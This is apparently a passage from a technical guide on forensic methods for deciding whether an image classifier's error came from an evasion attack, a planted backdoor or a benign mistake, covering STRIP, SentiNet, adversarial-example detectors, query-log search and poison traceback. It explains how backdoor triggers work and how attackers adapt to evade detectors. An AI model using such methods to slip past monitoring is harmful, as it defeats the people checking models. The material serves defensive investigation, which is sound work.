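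Masking removes the pixels that mattered most to the label. Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, rank the pixels with a method called Integrated Gradients. It adds up the gradient of the model's output $M$ along a straight path from a blank image $x'$ to the real one:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i M\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

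They then blank out the highest-ranked pixels and check the label. Ordinary images tended to keep their labels, while adversarial ones tended to lose them, most clearly when the attack was a physical patch. A backdoor trigger should behave like the patch, since the wrong label depends on the trigger. Masking therefore cannot distinguish evasion from a backdoor, but it helps locate the suspicious part of the image.

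### Blending with other images

A typical trigger works on any image, so it should also work on a mixture of two images. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, built a test on this idea. They blend the suspect input with $N$ ordinary images, give the mixtures to the model and compute the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

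Here $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model gives category $i$ for mixture $n$. With ten categories, $H$ runs from 0, when the model gives a single category probability 1 for each mixture, to 3.32, when it always gives all categories equal probability. A value below a threshold suggests a trigger. The tester sets the threshold by measuring $H$ on clean images and choosing what share of them the test may wrongly flag.

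In one demonstration, a small square in the corner of the image made a backdoored model classify every handwritten digit as a 7. When Gao and colleagues blended an ordinary 8 with other digits, the model's labels varied, but with the square on the 8, the label was 7 every time.

With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean inputs, STRIP caught all the triggered images in tests on CIFAR-10 photographs and on road signs. It missed 1.85% of the digits with the square trigger, although the paper's text gives a miss rate below 1% for all the tests. It also worked when the trigger was a cartoon figure covering the entire photograph.

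The formula measures how certain the model is about each mixture, so a model that confidently gave each mixture a different label would also score close to 0. An investigator should therefore record the labels as well as the entropy.

STRIP misses some triggers. Gao and colleagues planted one that made a model classify seven kinds of image as "horse" 98.2% of the time but worked on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. They consider STRIP ineffective against such selective triggers unless the defender already has triggered examples. Attackers can also train a model to evade STRIP. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) retrained a backdoored model until triggered and clean inputs had nearly identical entropy, and the trigger still succeeded 95.16% of the time. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), STRIP flagged none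 of 20 triggered images.

Evasion and benign error should therefore both produce a label that varies from mixture to mixture, so a varying label weakens the case for a backdoor but doesn't rule one out. A label that persists is stronger evidence, but it shows only that some pattern dominates the model's decision, not that anyone planted that pattern in training. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that an evasion attack can in principle cover many inputs too.

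### Pasting the suspicious part elsewhere

An investigator who has found a suspicious region can test it by copying it onto other images. *SentiNet* (2018) automates this. According to *SLAP* (2020), SentiNet finds the region that most influenced the label, overlays it on legitimate images and checks whether they are now misclassified too. A careful investigator would also paste a blank patch of the same size, because covering part of an object can change its label without any attack.

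*SentiNet* is designed to detect localised attacks of either kind. It was evaluated on triggers in compromised networks and adversarial patches against clean ones, so a positive result shows that a pattern strongly influences the network's output, but not whether the network was compromised.

A planted trigger should fail on the clean twin from the previous section, whereas a natural backdoor such as the tennis ball should work on both models. A universal patch may or may not transfer to the twin, so the investigator first has to measure how often new patches do.

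### Pushing the label back

An investigator can also use PGD, the repeated-step attack described earlier, to probe an image that is already misclassified, by running it against the current label and counting the steps until the label changes. Yin and colleagues reported in 2025 that triggered images needed substantially more steps than clean ones and often returned to their original labels. They tested convolutional networks, a long-established design for image classifiers.

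In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into small squares and passes information among them. They ran 15 steps of PGD from triggered images on publicly available backdoored models, with a limit of 8/255. Between 20% and 50% of these images returned to their original label. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the share was 22% to 25% for a pattern blended over the whole image and 35% to 48% for TrojanNN, an attack that uses a patch. A random choice among the other labels would give about 1%.

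To see why, the team looked at the activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer. They took pairs of images, one clean ($x$) and one with the trigger added ($x_t$), and averaged the difference at layer $l$:

$$r^l = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{(x,\,x_t)}\big(x_t^l - x^l\big)$$

$P$ is the number of pairs, and $r^l$ is the direction in which the trigger moves the network. Removing one such direction from the weights cut the triggers' average success rate from 97.7% to 6.7% across 33 models, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The backdoors therefore depended on that direction. When PGD started from triggered images, it moved against this direction in the later layers, even if the final label was not the original one. Karayalçin and colleagues infer that PGD needs the extra steps because it has to undo the trigger's internal effect before the label can change.

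They also ran five steps of PGD from clean images to test whether ordinary adversarial examples use a backdoor, and most did not. On CIFAR-100 models with 10% poisoned training data, the altered images received the attacker's target label only 0.2% of the time when the trigger was a blended pattern, 4.1% when it was a slight warping called WaNet, and about 41% when it was BPP, another nearly invisible trigger. The WaNet and BPP images that did receive the target label had moved largely in the trigger's direction. An evasion attack can thus activate a backdoor without containing the trigger, and an investigator who finds only the adversarial perturbation would miss the backdoor's role in the misclassification.

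The label an attack produces is a poor clue to whether a network has a backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found that untargeted PGD on backdoored CIFAR-10 networks did not favour the backdoor's target label, and it warns against treating this as a sign that no backdoor exists. Karayalçin and colleagues, who also used CIFAR-10 but tested different networks, found a stronger bias toward the target label.

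Measuring the trigger's direction requires knowing the trigger, and an investigator usually doesn't know it. Someone who has isolated a suspicious pattern could build the pairs by adding it to clean images. But all the models in these experiments were backdoored, so the results do not show what the same measurement would give for a universal patch on a clean model. Counting steps does not require knowing the trigger, but the count depends on the attacker's choices. If an evasion attacker aims for a confident mistake, the misclassification takes more steps to undo.

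### Detectors of adversarial examples

An adversarial example detector is a separate program that classifies inputs as clean or adversarial, often from the main model's internal activity. Many detectors performed well until attackers took them into account. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Carlini and Wagner evaded ten of them in 2017. Later teams also defeated other kinds of defence. Athalye and colleagues circumvented seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference, and Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen they examined from the following years.

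Adapting to a detector takes only a small change to the attack. If $D$ is the detector's suspicion score and $\lambda$ sets its importance, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x+\delta), z) - \lambda D(x+\delta)$$

The search then favours alterations that fool the classifier without triggering the detector. This is a more serious problem for a guard than for an investigator, because a guard's detector is in place before the attack and the attacker can study it. An investigator can choose or train a detector afterwards, so the attacker would have had to guess which one to evade.

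*From Pixels to Trajectory* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents TRAIT, a detector that relies on copies of the model from every epoch, or pass through the training data. It gives the input to all of them and measures how far each earlier copy's output is from the final model's. The sequence of these distances differs between adversarial examples and clean inputs. TRAIT filters out noise, converts the sequence into frequencies and flags anything unlike the clean examples it has learned from, so it needs no examples of attacks.

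TRAIT caught more than 97% of adversarial examples in most tests, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The abstract says it exceeded 97% in all of them, but the paper's tables include 96.44% for one PGD setting and 95.46% for an attack on temperature forecasts. On CIFAR-10, TRAIT still caught about 95% to 96% when it used the final model and ten copies from early in training, so an operator need not store every copy.

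In the adaptive test, the attacker had all the stored copies and tried to imitate a clean sequence. Close imitation cut the attack's success rate to 3.3%, and TRAIT still caught 95.2% of the successful attacks. The test used one dataset and FGSM, a single-step attack. An attacker who took many steps would probably find better imitations, so the result is encouraging but not strong evidence that TRAIT resists adaptive attacks.

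Detector tests in papers from 2026 reflect the earlier failures. *USAD* (2026) gives a PGD attacker full access to both classifier and detector, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers a detector from one network to another, also ends its evaluation with attacks that target classifier and detector together. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, sets the false-alarm rate at 2% and tests the detector on familiar data, on a new dataset and on an attack method not used to build it. An investigator should give most weight to the new-attack test, because they usually won't know which method a real attacker used.

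Half the images in that last evaluation are adversarial, which makes precision look better than it would be in use. Suppose a detector catches 90% of adversarial images and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. On an evenly split test set, about 98% of its alarms are correct. If one image in a hundred is adversarial, only about 31% are correct.

Detectors learn to separate adversarial examples from clean inputs, most of which the model classifies correctly, but an investigator has to separate adversarial examples from benign errors. TRAIT's clean training set excludes misclassified images by design. One model in the TRAIT study had an accuracy of 76.89%, so almost a quarter of its ordinary test images were benign errors, and the detector's 1% false-alarm rate may not hold for them. Before relying on any detector, an investigator should run it on a few hundred known benign errors from the same model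 and use the resulting false-alarm rate.

### Searching the query log

An attack that works from the model's answers sends near-identical queries, which stand out in a log. Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ImageNet photographs. Blacklight searches all the images a service receives for such near-duplicates.

Comparing every new image with millions of old ones would take too long, so Blacklight gives each image a short fingerprint. It rounds the pixel values, cuts the image into overlapping strips, and computes a hash of each strip. With strips of 20 values, a 32 by 32 colour photograph yields 3,053 hashes, of which Blacklight keeps 50 as the fingerprint. A small alteration affects few strips, so two nearly identical images share most of their fingerprint. If the overlap exceeds a threshold, Blacklight flags both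 images.

The team tested Blacklight against five attacks, including the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. It detected all of them before they succeeded, usually within two to six queries. Detecting the Boundary Attack took longer, though still fewer than 40 queries on average, because that attack starts from a picture of something else.

Investigators search backward through earlier queries from the disputed input. A series of images that converges on that input is strong evidence of evasion, since neither a backdoor nor a benign error requires one. The search should cover all accounts, because attackers can spread their queries over many. Investigators also have to allow for harmless repetition. A car's camera records dozens of almost identical frames as the car approaches a sign, but those frames change with the car's movement, not in response to the model's answers.

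Saving the fingerprints alone may not be enough, because Blacklight mixes a secret value into its hashes and can replace that value whenever it clears its records. Without the old secret, an investigator cannot compare the old fingerprints with the disputed image.

Attackers have since developed methods to get past detectors of this type. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tested a newer detector against one of these methods, OARS. The attack still produced adversarial examples, but only by adding a lot of noise, which the paper says defeats the attack's purpose. That is true if the attacker needs the image to look normal, but an attacker who only wants the wrong label may not care about the noise.

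Evasion is still possible if the log shows no earlier queries from the attacker, because an attacker with a substitute model or a stolen copy of the parameters may send the target only the finished image. If the attacker trained the substitute on the target's answers, the log will contain the queries used to get them, but these may be varied images that don't resemble the final one.

### Identifying the attack algorithm

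If the evidence points to evasion, the alteration itself may show how someone computed it. Two studies from 2021 trained classifiers to recognise the method. Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, used FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack to build adversarial examples against three networks, and kept only those that worked. Another network then had to name the attack. Guessing would be right a third of the time. On CIFAR-10, with changes measured by $L_2$ distance, it identified each attack at these rates:

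| Network attacked | FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97% | 48% | 62% |
| VGG16 | 97% | 83% | 30% |
| ResNet50 | 99% | 78% | 57% |

FGSM is easy to recognise, but the two methods that search for small changes are much harder to tell apart. When Dotter and colleagues used the $L_\infty$ versions of FGSM and DeepFool, the recognition rate for DeepFool on VGG16 fell to 10%, well below chance. On handwritten digits, the same versions gave almost perfect results. They could not establish whether their classifier had learned a signature of each algorithm or only the size of its changes.

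They also assumed that every input was known to be adversarial and gave the classifier no "unknown" option. It would therefore attribute a backdoor trigger, a benign error or a new kind of attack to one of the three methods.

*Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Goebel, Bunk and colleagues, 2021) tested a classifier with 13 categories, one for untouched images and 12 for combinations of attack, settings and target network. Working directly from the pixels, it recognised each PGD category at least 95% of the time. It correctly identified only 70.4% of images altered by the weakest FGSM attack on VGG16, and mistook 24.4% for untouched images. It also labelled 13.6% of untouched images as attacked. A version that used statistics of neighbouring pixels reduced this to 5.9%, but it attributed 74.6% of the weakest VGG16 attacks to the wrong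 network.

Goebel and colleagues describe their method as effective against attacks absent from the training set, but those attacks were FGSM and PGD with different step sizes or numbers of steps, not new algorithms. Neither study included patches or stickers. Investigators learn little about the attacker even from a correct identification, because all of these algorithms are available in free software. It is more useful for checking a particular suspect, whose computer may contain the same tool with the same settings.

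## Testing whether training data caused the error

Tests of the input can show what triggers a wrong label, but they rarely show where the model's weakness came from. To find out whether particular training examples were necessary for the error, an investigator can retrain the model without them and see whether the error disappears. The clean twin does this when the investigator already suspects particular data, such as one supplier's images. Often the investigator has no such lead, and trying every group of examples is infeasible, since even 100 examples form about $10^{30}$ groups.

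*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) introduced a traceback method for neural networks that starts from one misclassification and looks for the group of training examples responsible. The investigator needs the model's parameters, the whole training set and the training code, but does not need to know what kind of poisoning to look for. The method assumes that the attacker supplied at most half of the data and could not tamper with the training software or the finished parameters.

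### Grouping the data by its effect on the model

A single poisoned example usually has little effect, so the method searches for groups. It first gives each training example $x$ a position, computed as a gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}(F(x), \mathrm{NULL})$$

$F$ is the suspect model, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters of its final layer. NULL is an artificial "nothing learned" label that gives every category the same probability. The gradient estimates how the final layer would differ if the model had learned nothing from $x$.

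For a standard final layer and $K$ categories, this gradient equals

$$\Big(p(x) - \tfrac{1}{K}\Big)\, h(x)^\top$$

where $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities the model gives and $h(x)$ is the list of activations entering the final layer. Two examples therefore lie close together if the model gives them the same label on the basis of similar activations. A real speed limit sign and a stop sign with a yellow square may both get the label "speed limit", but they probably reach it through different activations, so the two kinds of image should separate.

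A standard algorithm called k-means then splits the examples into two clusters by assigning each to the nearer of two centres. For large models, Shan and colleagues computed the examples' positions from a random 1% of the final layer's weights, which made no visible difference to accuracy.

### Unlearning a cluster

The next step is to estimate how a model trained without one of the clusters, $D_1$, would have treated the event. Retraining for every cluster would take too long, so the method uses unlearning. It continues training the suspect model with a new objective:

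$$\min_\theta \Big( \sum_{(x,y)\in D_1} \mathcal{L}(F(x), \mathrm{NULL}) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D\setminus D_1} \mathcal{L}(F(x), y) \Big)$$

The first sum pushes the model toward equal probabilities on the cluster, and the second preserves what the model learned from the rest of the training set $D$. The result is a new model, $F^-$.

The event consists of an input $x_a$ and the wrong label $y_a$. The method clears the cluster if

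$$\mathcal{L}(F(x_a), y_a) \ge \mathcal{L}(F^-(x_a), y_a)$$

The loss here is measured against the wrong label, so a low loss means that the model makes the mistake confidently. If the loss does not rise when the cluster goes, the error did not need that cluster. If the loss rises, the cluster stays under suspicion. (The sentence that introduces this formula in the paper describes the attack's confidence as not increasing, which is the reverse. The losses reported in the paper agree with the formula.)

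The difference between unlearning a poisoned cluster and an innocent one can be very large. In the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, the average loss on the event was 0.09 before unlearning, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the wrong label. Unlearning an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02 (about 98%), while unlearning a poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91 (about 0.1%). Equal probabilities for all ten categories would give a loss of only 2.3, so after the poisoned cluster was unlearned, the model gave the attacker's label a much lower probability than if it had merely been unsure about the image.

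Shan and colleagues support the rule with a theorem. Let $q$ be the poisoned share of the data before the removal and $q^-$ the share afterwards, and let $\mathcal{L}_p$ be the average loss on the attacker's inputs, measured against the wrong label. Then

$$(q^- - q)\,\big(\mathcal{L}_p(F) - \mathcal{L}_p(F^-)\big) \ge 0$$

If removing a cluster lowers the loss, the second factor is positive, so the poisoned share of the remaining data cannot have fallen. A cleared cluster is therefore no richer in poison than the data left behind, though it may still contain some. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible model. A second version allows for ordinary training but requires a convex loss, meaning one with no separate valleys, and neural networks do not have one. Both versions also assume that someone poisoned the data, so they justify searching for poison but not concluding that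 there was none.

### A search in two rounds

Suppose a training set contains 9,500 honest road-sign images and 500 stop signs with a yellow square and the label "speed limit". The event is a new photograph of a stop sign with a yellow square, which the model labels "speed limit" with a loss of 0.09. With invented but realistic losses, the search might run like this:

| Round | Cluster unlearned | Loss on the event | Outcome |
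|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 6,000 honest images | 0.04 | Cleared |
| 1 | B: 3,500 honest and 500 poisoned images | 6.50 | Still suspect |
| 2 | C: the 3,500 honest images from B | 0.05 | Cleared |
| 2 | D: the 500 poisoned images | 6.90 | Still suspect |

In the second round, the method splits only cluster B, but it still unlearns each part from the original model, which was trained on all 10,000 images. It then tries to split D. Unlearning either half weakens the link between the yellow square and the label, so the loss rises both times. Neither half is cleared, so the search ends and reports D.

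### Accuracy on known poisonings

Shan and colleagues used one graphics card to test the method on six kinds of poisoning, with 1,000 events for each combination of attack and dataset.

| Attack | Data | Poisoned share | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| BadNets | ImageNet | 10% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Trojan, an optimised trigger | VGGFace | 10% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
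| Eyeglasses as a trigger | Wenger Face | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope, triggerless | CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Bullseye Polytope, triggerless | ImageNet | 0.01% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
| Witches' Brew, triggerless | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Witches' Brew, triggerless | ImageNet | 1% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Clean-label malware backdoor | EMBER | 1% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

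In the first row, the attacker poisoned 5,000 images. The method found about 4,945 of them and flagged about 25 clean ones. The triggerless attacks were harder to trace because their poisoned images lie close to clean ones. Bullseye Polytope, which arranges poisoned images around the target in the network's internal representation, took 10.7 rounds to trace on average on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.2 for BadNets.

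The poisoned examples that the method missed seem to have done little harm. In the eyeglasses attack, repeating the attack without the missed examples lowered its success rate by only 0.08%, while leaving out the same number of randomly chosen poisoned examples lowered it by 1.02%.

Defences that look for unusual training data without using the misclassification did much worse on some attacks. Shan and colleagues adapted spectral signatures, which looks for outliers in the network's representations. It came close to their method on BadNets, but its precision was 43.2% on the eyeglasses attack and 2.1% on the malware backdoor. Deep k-NN, which flags examples whose neighbours have other labels, had a precision of 36% to 58% on the triggerless attacks.

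Traceback did much worse in a later test. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, ran the method of Shan and colleagues on 20,431 CIFAR-10 images unevenly divided among categories. The attacker's label belonged to one of the larger categories, and a tenth of the images contained the trigger. The method found every poisoned example but also flagged 18.9% of the clean ones, so its precision, the share of flagged images that were poisoned, was about 37%. Clean examples with the attacker's label also push the model toward that label, so the method can flag them too. Real training sets are often unbalanced, so this result may be a better guide to practice than the table.

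### Ruling out poisoning

Shan and colleagues also use the first round to decide whether poisoning caused the misclassification. If they can't clear either cluster, they conclude that the cause was something else and stop.

A poisoned model learns the planted behaviour from the poisoned examples, so the error should persist even if the model unlearns many clean ones. An evasion attack or a benign error instead depends on details of how the loss varies with the parameters and the input. Unlearning any large part of the data disturbs those details, so the loss on the wrong label should rise whichever cluster the method removes.

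The researchers tested the method with four evasion attacks: PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. Each attack could change an input value by at most 0.05. They built 100 adversarial examples with each attack on each of the five datasets, 2,000 in all, and added 100 benign errors per dataset. The method classified all 2,500 events as non-poisoning.

The method also seems to have rarely made the opposite mistake of dismissing a real poisoning. In each row of the table, the standard deviation of recall across the 1,000 events was at most 0.2 percentage points. A single dismissed event would have had a recall of zero and raised the standard deviation to about 3 points, so the method dismissed none if the results include every event.

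Shan and colleagues describe the ruling as a first step and warn that a false flag attack could make it implicate an innocent supplier. They want a person to confirm any finding before anyone makes a lasting decision.

### How much 2,500 correct rulings prove

Zero false positives in a test does not mean a false-positive rate of zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no false positives in $n$ independent events is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on $p$ of about $3/n$, with 95% confidence:

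| Events tested | False positives | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 evasion events | 0 | 0.15% |
| 500 benign errors | 0 | 0.6% |
| 100 events from one attack on one dataset | 0 | 3% |

These bounds apply only to events like those tested, and they are probably too low even for those. The positions of the training examples do not depend on the event, so the first split is essentially the same for every event on the same model. If Shan and colleagues used one model per dataset, their 2,500 events tested only about five first splits. An unlucky split on another model could produce many false positives at once.

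Shan and colleagues report that their model is 99.9% accurate on Wenger Face, a dataset with 762 training photographs. At that accuracy, finding 100 different benign errors would take about 100,000 test photographs. The paper doesn't explain where the 100 errors came from, so some may be repeats or come from another model. Without Wenger Face, the upper bound for benign errors is 0.75%.

The paper also does not state whether the models in this test were clean or already poisoned. If they were clean, the test shows that the method does not report poisoning where there is none. But an investigator may also face a poisoned model that made an unrelated mistake, and a test on clean models would not cover that case. The method might then find real poison and wrongly identify it as the cause of the misclassification.

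As with detectors of adversarial examples, false alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If one error in a thousand comes from poisoning, a false-positive rate of 0.6% would produce about six false findings for each true one, and even a rate of 0.15% would produce more false findings than true ones. The test results are compatible with either rate, so a finding is much more convincing if other evidence already pointed to poisoning.

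### How the method could accuse the wrong supplier

If nobody poisoned the data, a first round that clears only one of the two clusters is dangerous, because the search then continues and later rounds cannot return "not poisoning". Whatever remains at the end counts as poison, and the investigator looks up who supplied it.

Adversarial examples often transfer to separately trained models. The unlearned model $F^-$ is much closer to the suspect model than a separately trained one would be, because unlearning starts from the suspect model's parameters. Some adversarial examples that fool the suspect model should therefore still fool $F^-$.

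However, a surviving wrong label is not enough to clear a cluster, because the rule is based on the loss. An attacker who optimises an image against one model generally reaches an unusually low loss on that model, and almost any change to the model will raise it. The wrong label may survive while the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.30, and the method would still correctly leave the cluster uncleared. This probably explains the test results better than the claim that unlearning destroys the error.

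An image built to fool several substitute models could cause trouble, because it is not tuned to the suspect model in particular and its loss could go down as easily as up when that model changes. All four attacks in the test worked directly against the model under investigation. Three of them leave the image just past the boundary between two labels. The fourth, PGD, can produce confident mistakes, but it accounts for only 500 of the events. Shan and colleagues did not test patches, transferred examples or examples built to survive unlearning, so it is unknown how often these would lead to a false accusation.

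Accidental mislabelling can cause the same result. Suppose a labelling contractor accidentally marked 200 photographs of faded stop signs as speed limit signs, and the model then makes the same mistake on a new faded sign. Removing those photographs from the training data would fix the error, and removing the other data would not. Traceback would therefore correctly identify the contractor's images as the cause, but the error would still be benign. Randomly chosen errors on standard test sets probably include few such cases.

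An investigator can measure some of these risks on the suspect model. The first split already exists, so each additional event needs only a few evaluations of the two unlearned models. The investigator should run known benign errors, several kinds of new adversarial examples and some transferred ones, and count how often exactly one cluster clears. The investigator should also repeat the unlearning with different random settings, because a cluster that clears when the loss falls from 0.090 to 0.089 may not clear the next time.

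### Scoring examples one at a time

An older approach gives each training example a separate score. The influence of an example is the change in loss that would follow if the example had been missing from training. Influence functions estimate this without retraining:

$$I(x_i) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\Theta \mathcal{L}(F(x_a), y_a)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\Theta \mathcal{L}(F(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A high score means that removing $x_i$ would raise the loss on the wrong label, so $x_i$ contributed to the error.

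$H$ has a row and a column for every parameter, which makes the calculation very slow for large networks. When Shan and colleagues tried influence functions on BadNets, precision and recall stayed below 69% on CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics cards.

A cheaper method, TracIn, uses copies of the model saved during training. It multiplies the gradient for the training example by the gradient for the event at each saved copy $t$, and adds up the results:

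$$\sum_t \frac{\eta_t}{b}\, \big\langle \nabla_\Theta \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i; \Theta_t),\; \nabla_\Theta \mathcal{L}(x_a, y_a; \Theta_t) \big\rangle$$

where $\eta_t$ is the size of the training step and $b$ is the number of examples in each step. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found a weakness that TracIn shares with influence functions. Once the model fits an example confidently, the example's gradient is almost zero, so its score is low however much it taught the model. Poisoned examples are often of this kind. In *UTrace* (2024), a study of tracing poison to the owners of data, backdoor examples had a much lower loss than typical examples when they made up 5% of the training set.

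Hammoudeh and Lowd address this by renormalising, or dividing each gradient by its length so that only its direction counts. To demonstrate the problem, they added 150 handwritten digits to 10,000 ordinary pictures. The older methods failed to rank those digits as important when the model classified a new digit. Renormalising improved a combined measure of precision and recall by up to 25 times.

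A ranking alone cannot show that anyone poisoned the data, because every prediction has a most influential example. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore compare the event with other test inputs. The target of a poisoning attack should have unusually many highly influential training examples, whereas an ordinary prediction usually has many weak influences and few strong ones. This comparison can rule out poisoning, but it is harder to interpret for rare inputs. As they point out, networks can learn a rare case from one or two examples, so an error on a rare kind of sign might depend on very few images even if nobody poisoned the data.

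Hammoudeh and Lowd list tests on backdoors, data poisoning and a poisoner who tries to get around their method, but none on evasion attacks. *Delta-Influence* (2024), which presents a later influence-based method, likewise describes tests on three types of poisoning.

### When the investigator cannot see the data

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client trains the model on its own examples and sends the resulting parameter changes to a central server, which combines the changes from all clients. The server has no training set to search, so an investigator can at best identify the clients responsible.

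FLForensics, the method that Jia and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses copies of the shared model and the clients' updates, which the server saves at intervals during training. It gives each client $i$ a score:

$$s_i = -\sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(x_a, y_a; \Theta_t)^\top g_t^{(i)}$$

where $g_t^{(i)}$ is the client's update in round $t$. A high score means that the client's updates made the wrong label more likely. An honest client with many speed limit signs may also score highly, because its updates make that label more likely for all sorts of images. Jia and colleagues therefore calculate a second score, $s'_i$, for the same label and an unrelated input, such as an image of random noise. An honest client with many speed limit signs should score highly on both, but a malicious client mainly on the event.

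Across 15 combinations of dataset and attack, FLForensics wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of the honest clients and missed at most 12.5% of the malicious ones. It usually flagged 10% to 16% of the honest clients when it used only the first score. A version for ordinary training flagged 0.8% of clean examples on the unbalanced CIFAR-10 data described above, compared with 18.9% for Shan and colleagues' method.

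Jia and colleagues also adapted FLForensics to recognise errors that poisoning did not cause. The adapted method rules out poisoning if the two scores are similar, with a ratio between 0.2 and 5, in every suspicious group of clients. It was right for 48 of 50 poisoned inputs and 49 of 50 other errors. With one false positive in 50, the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is about 9%, which is a weak basis for accusing anyone. Jia and colleagues do not mention adversarial examples among the 50 other errors, and an adversarial example could easily score differently from random noise even if every client were honest.

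### Methods from 2026

*PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler traceback method for clean-label poisoning. The method takes the training images that carry the label the model wrongly gave and compares their internal representations with that of the misclassified image. It splits the nearest training images into two clusters and attributes the error to the cluster whose centre is closer to the misclassified image. With 25 neighbours, it reached 99% precision and 95% recall on Bullseye Polytope.

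The method always attributes the error to one of the clusters, so it cannot rule out poisoning. Given an adversarial example or a benign error, it would still return a list of suspect data. The paper's formula attributes the error to the closer cluster, as the explanation requires, but the printed algorithm attributes it to the farther one.

The test conditions were also unusual. The attacker poisoned 10% or 20% of the data, and the model's accuracy on clean images fell to about 36.7%. Bullseye Polytope normally leaves accuracy almost unchanged, and in Shan and colleagues' test it needed only 0.01% of the data. An operator would notice such a fall without any traceback, so the reported precision is weak evidence of how well traceback would work on a single puzzling error.

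Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, address a later stage, when an expert has already confirmed a few poisoned examples and wants to find the rest. By default, the method needs 2 confirmed poisoned examples and 20 confirmed clean ones. It trains a separate network to place similar images close together, then estimates the probability that a training image $x_i$ is poisoned:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j} \exp(\tau \cdot \mathrm{sim}(x_i, x_j))\, g_j}{\sum_{j} \exp(\tau \cdot \mathrm{sim}(x_i, x_j))}$$

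The sums run over the 22 confirmed examples, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar two images' representations are. $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, and $\tau$ controls how much extra weight the closest matches get. SAGE removes any image that scores at least 0.5.

On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in tests of three triggerless attacks, but 35% to 51% of the images it removed were clean. Losing those clean images is reasonable when cleaning a training set, since the removals came to at most 2% of the data, but the removals would be a poor basis for blaming suppliers. SAGE also does not take a misclassification event as input, so it cannot connect the poison it finds to a particular error.

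Confirming those first two examples may be difficult. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected data from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct. If an investigator inspects the examples a traceback flags and sees nothing wrong, that is therefore only weak evidence that they are clean.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the investigator needs | Can it rule out poisoning? | Tests on errors without poisoning |
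|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | The model, all training data and the training code | Yes | 2,000 evasion events and 500 benign errors |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd | All training data, saved copies of the model and other test inputs | Yes | Evasion not among the attacks listed |
| FLForensics | Saved copies of the shared model and clients' updates | Yes, with the added rule | 50 other errors, with no mention of evasion |
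| PIFC-CLD | The model and the training images with the label it wrongly gave | No | None described |
| SAGE | All training data, 22 confirmed examples and a separate dataset | No, it does not examine an event | None described |

### Checking the result by retraining

Unlearning and influence scores both approximate retraining, so the natural way to check them is to retrain. The investigator should train models on three versions of the data: the full training set, the set without the flagged examples, and the set without an equal number of other examples with the same label. The third version shows whether removing that many examples with that label would have changed the result anyway. Because training varies from run to run, the investigator should train several models on each version.

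Suppose ten models trained on each version give these results:

| Training data | Models that repeat the error |
|---|---|
| Everything | 10 of 10 |
| Without the flagged examples | 0 of 10 |
| Without an equal number of others | 10 of 10 |

If the flagged examples made no difference, a split this clean between the first two rows would occur about once in 185,000 comparisons. This is strong evidence that the error depended on those examples, though they could have been mislabelled by accident.

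If new models trained on all the data (the first row) rarely repeat the error, it probably depends on something specific to the model that failed. That fits evasion or a benign error better than a reliable backdoor, but it could also mean that someone tampered with the model. Triggerless poisoning is harder to exclude because it may not work on every run. In Han and colleagues' tests, one such attack, feature collision, succeeded in only 15% to 35% of trials without any defence.

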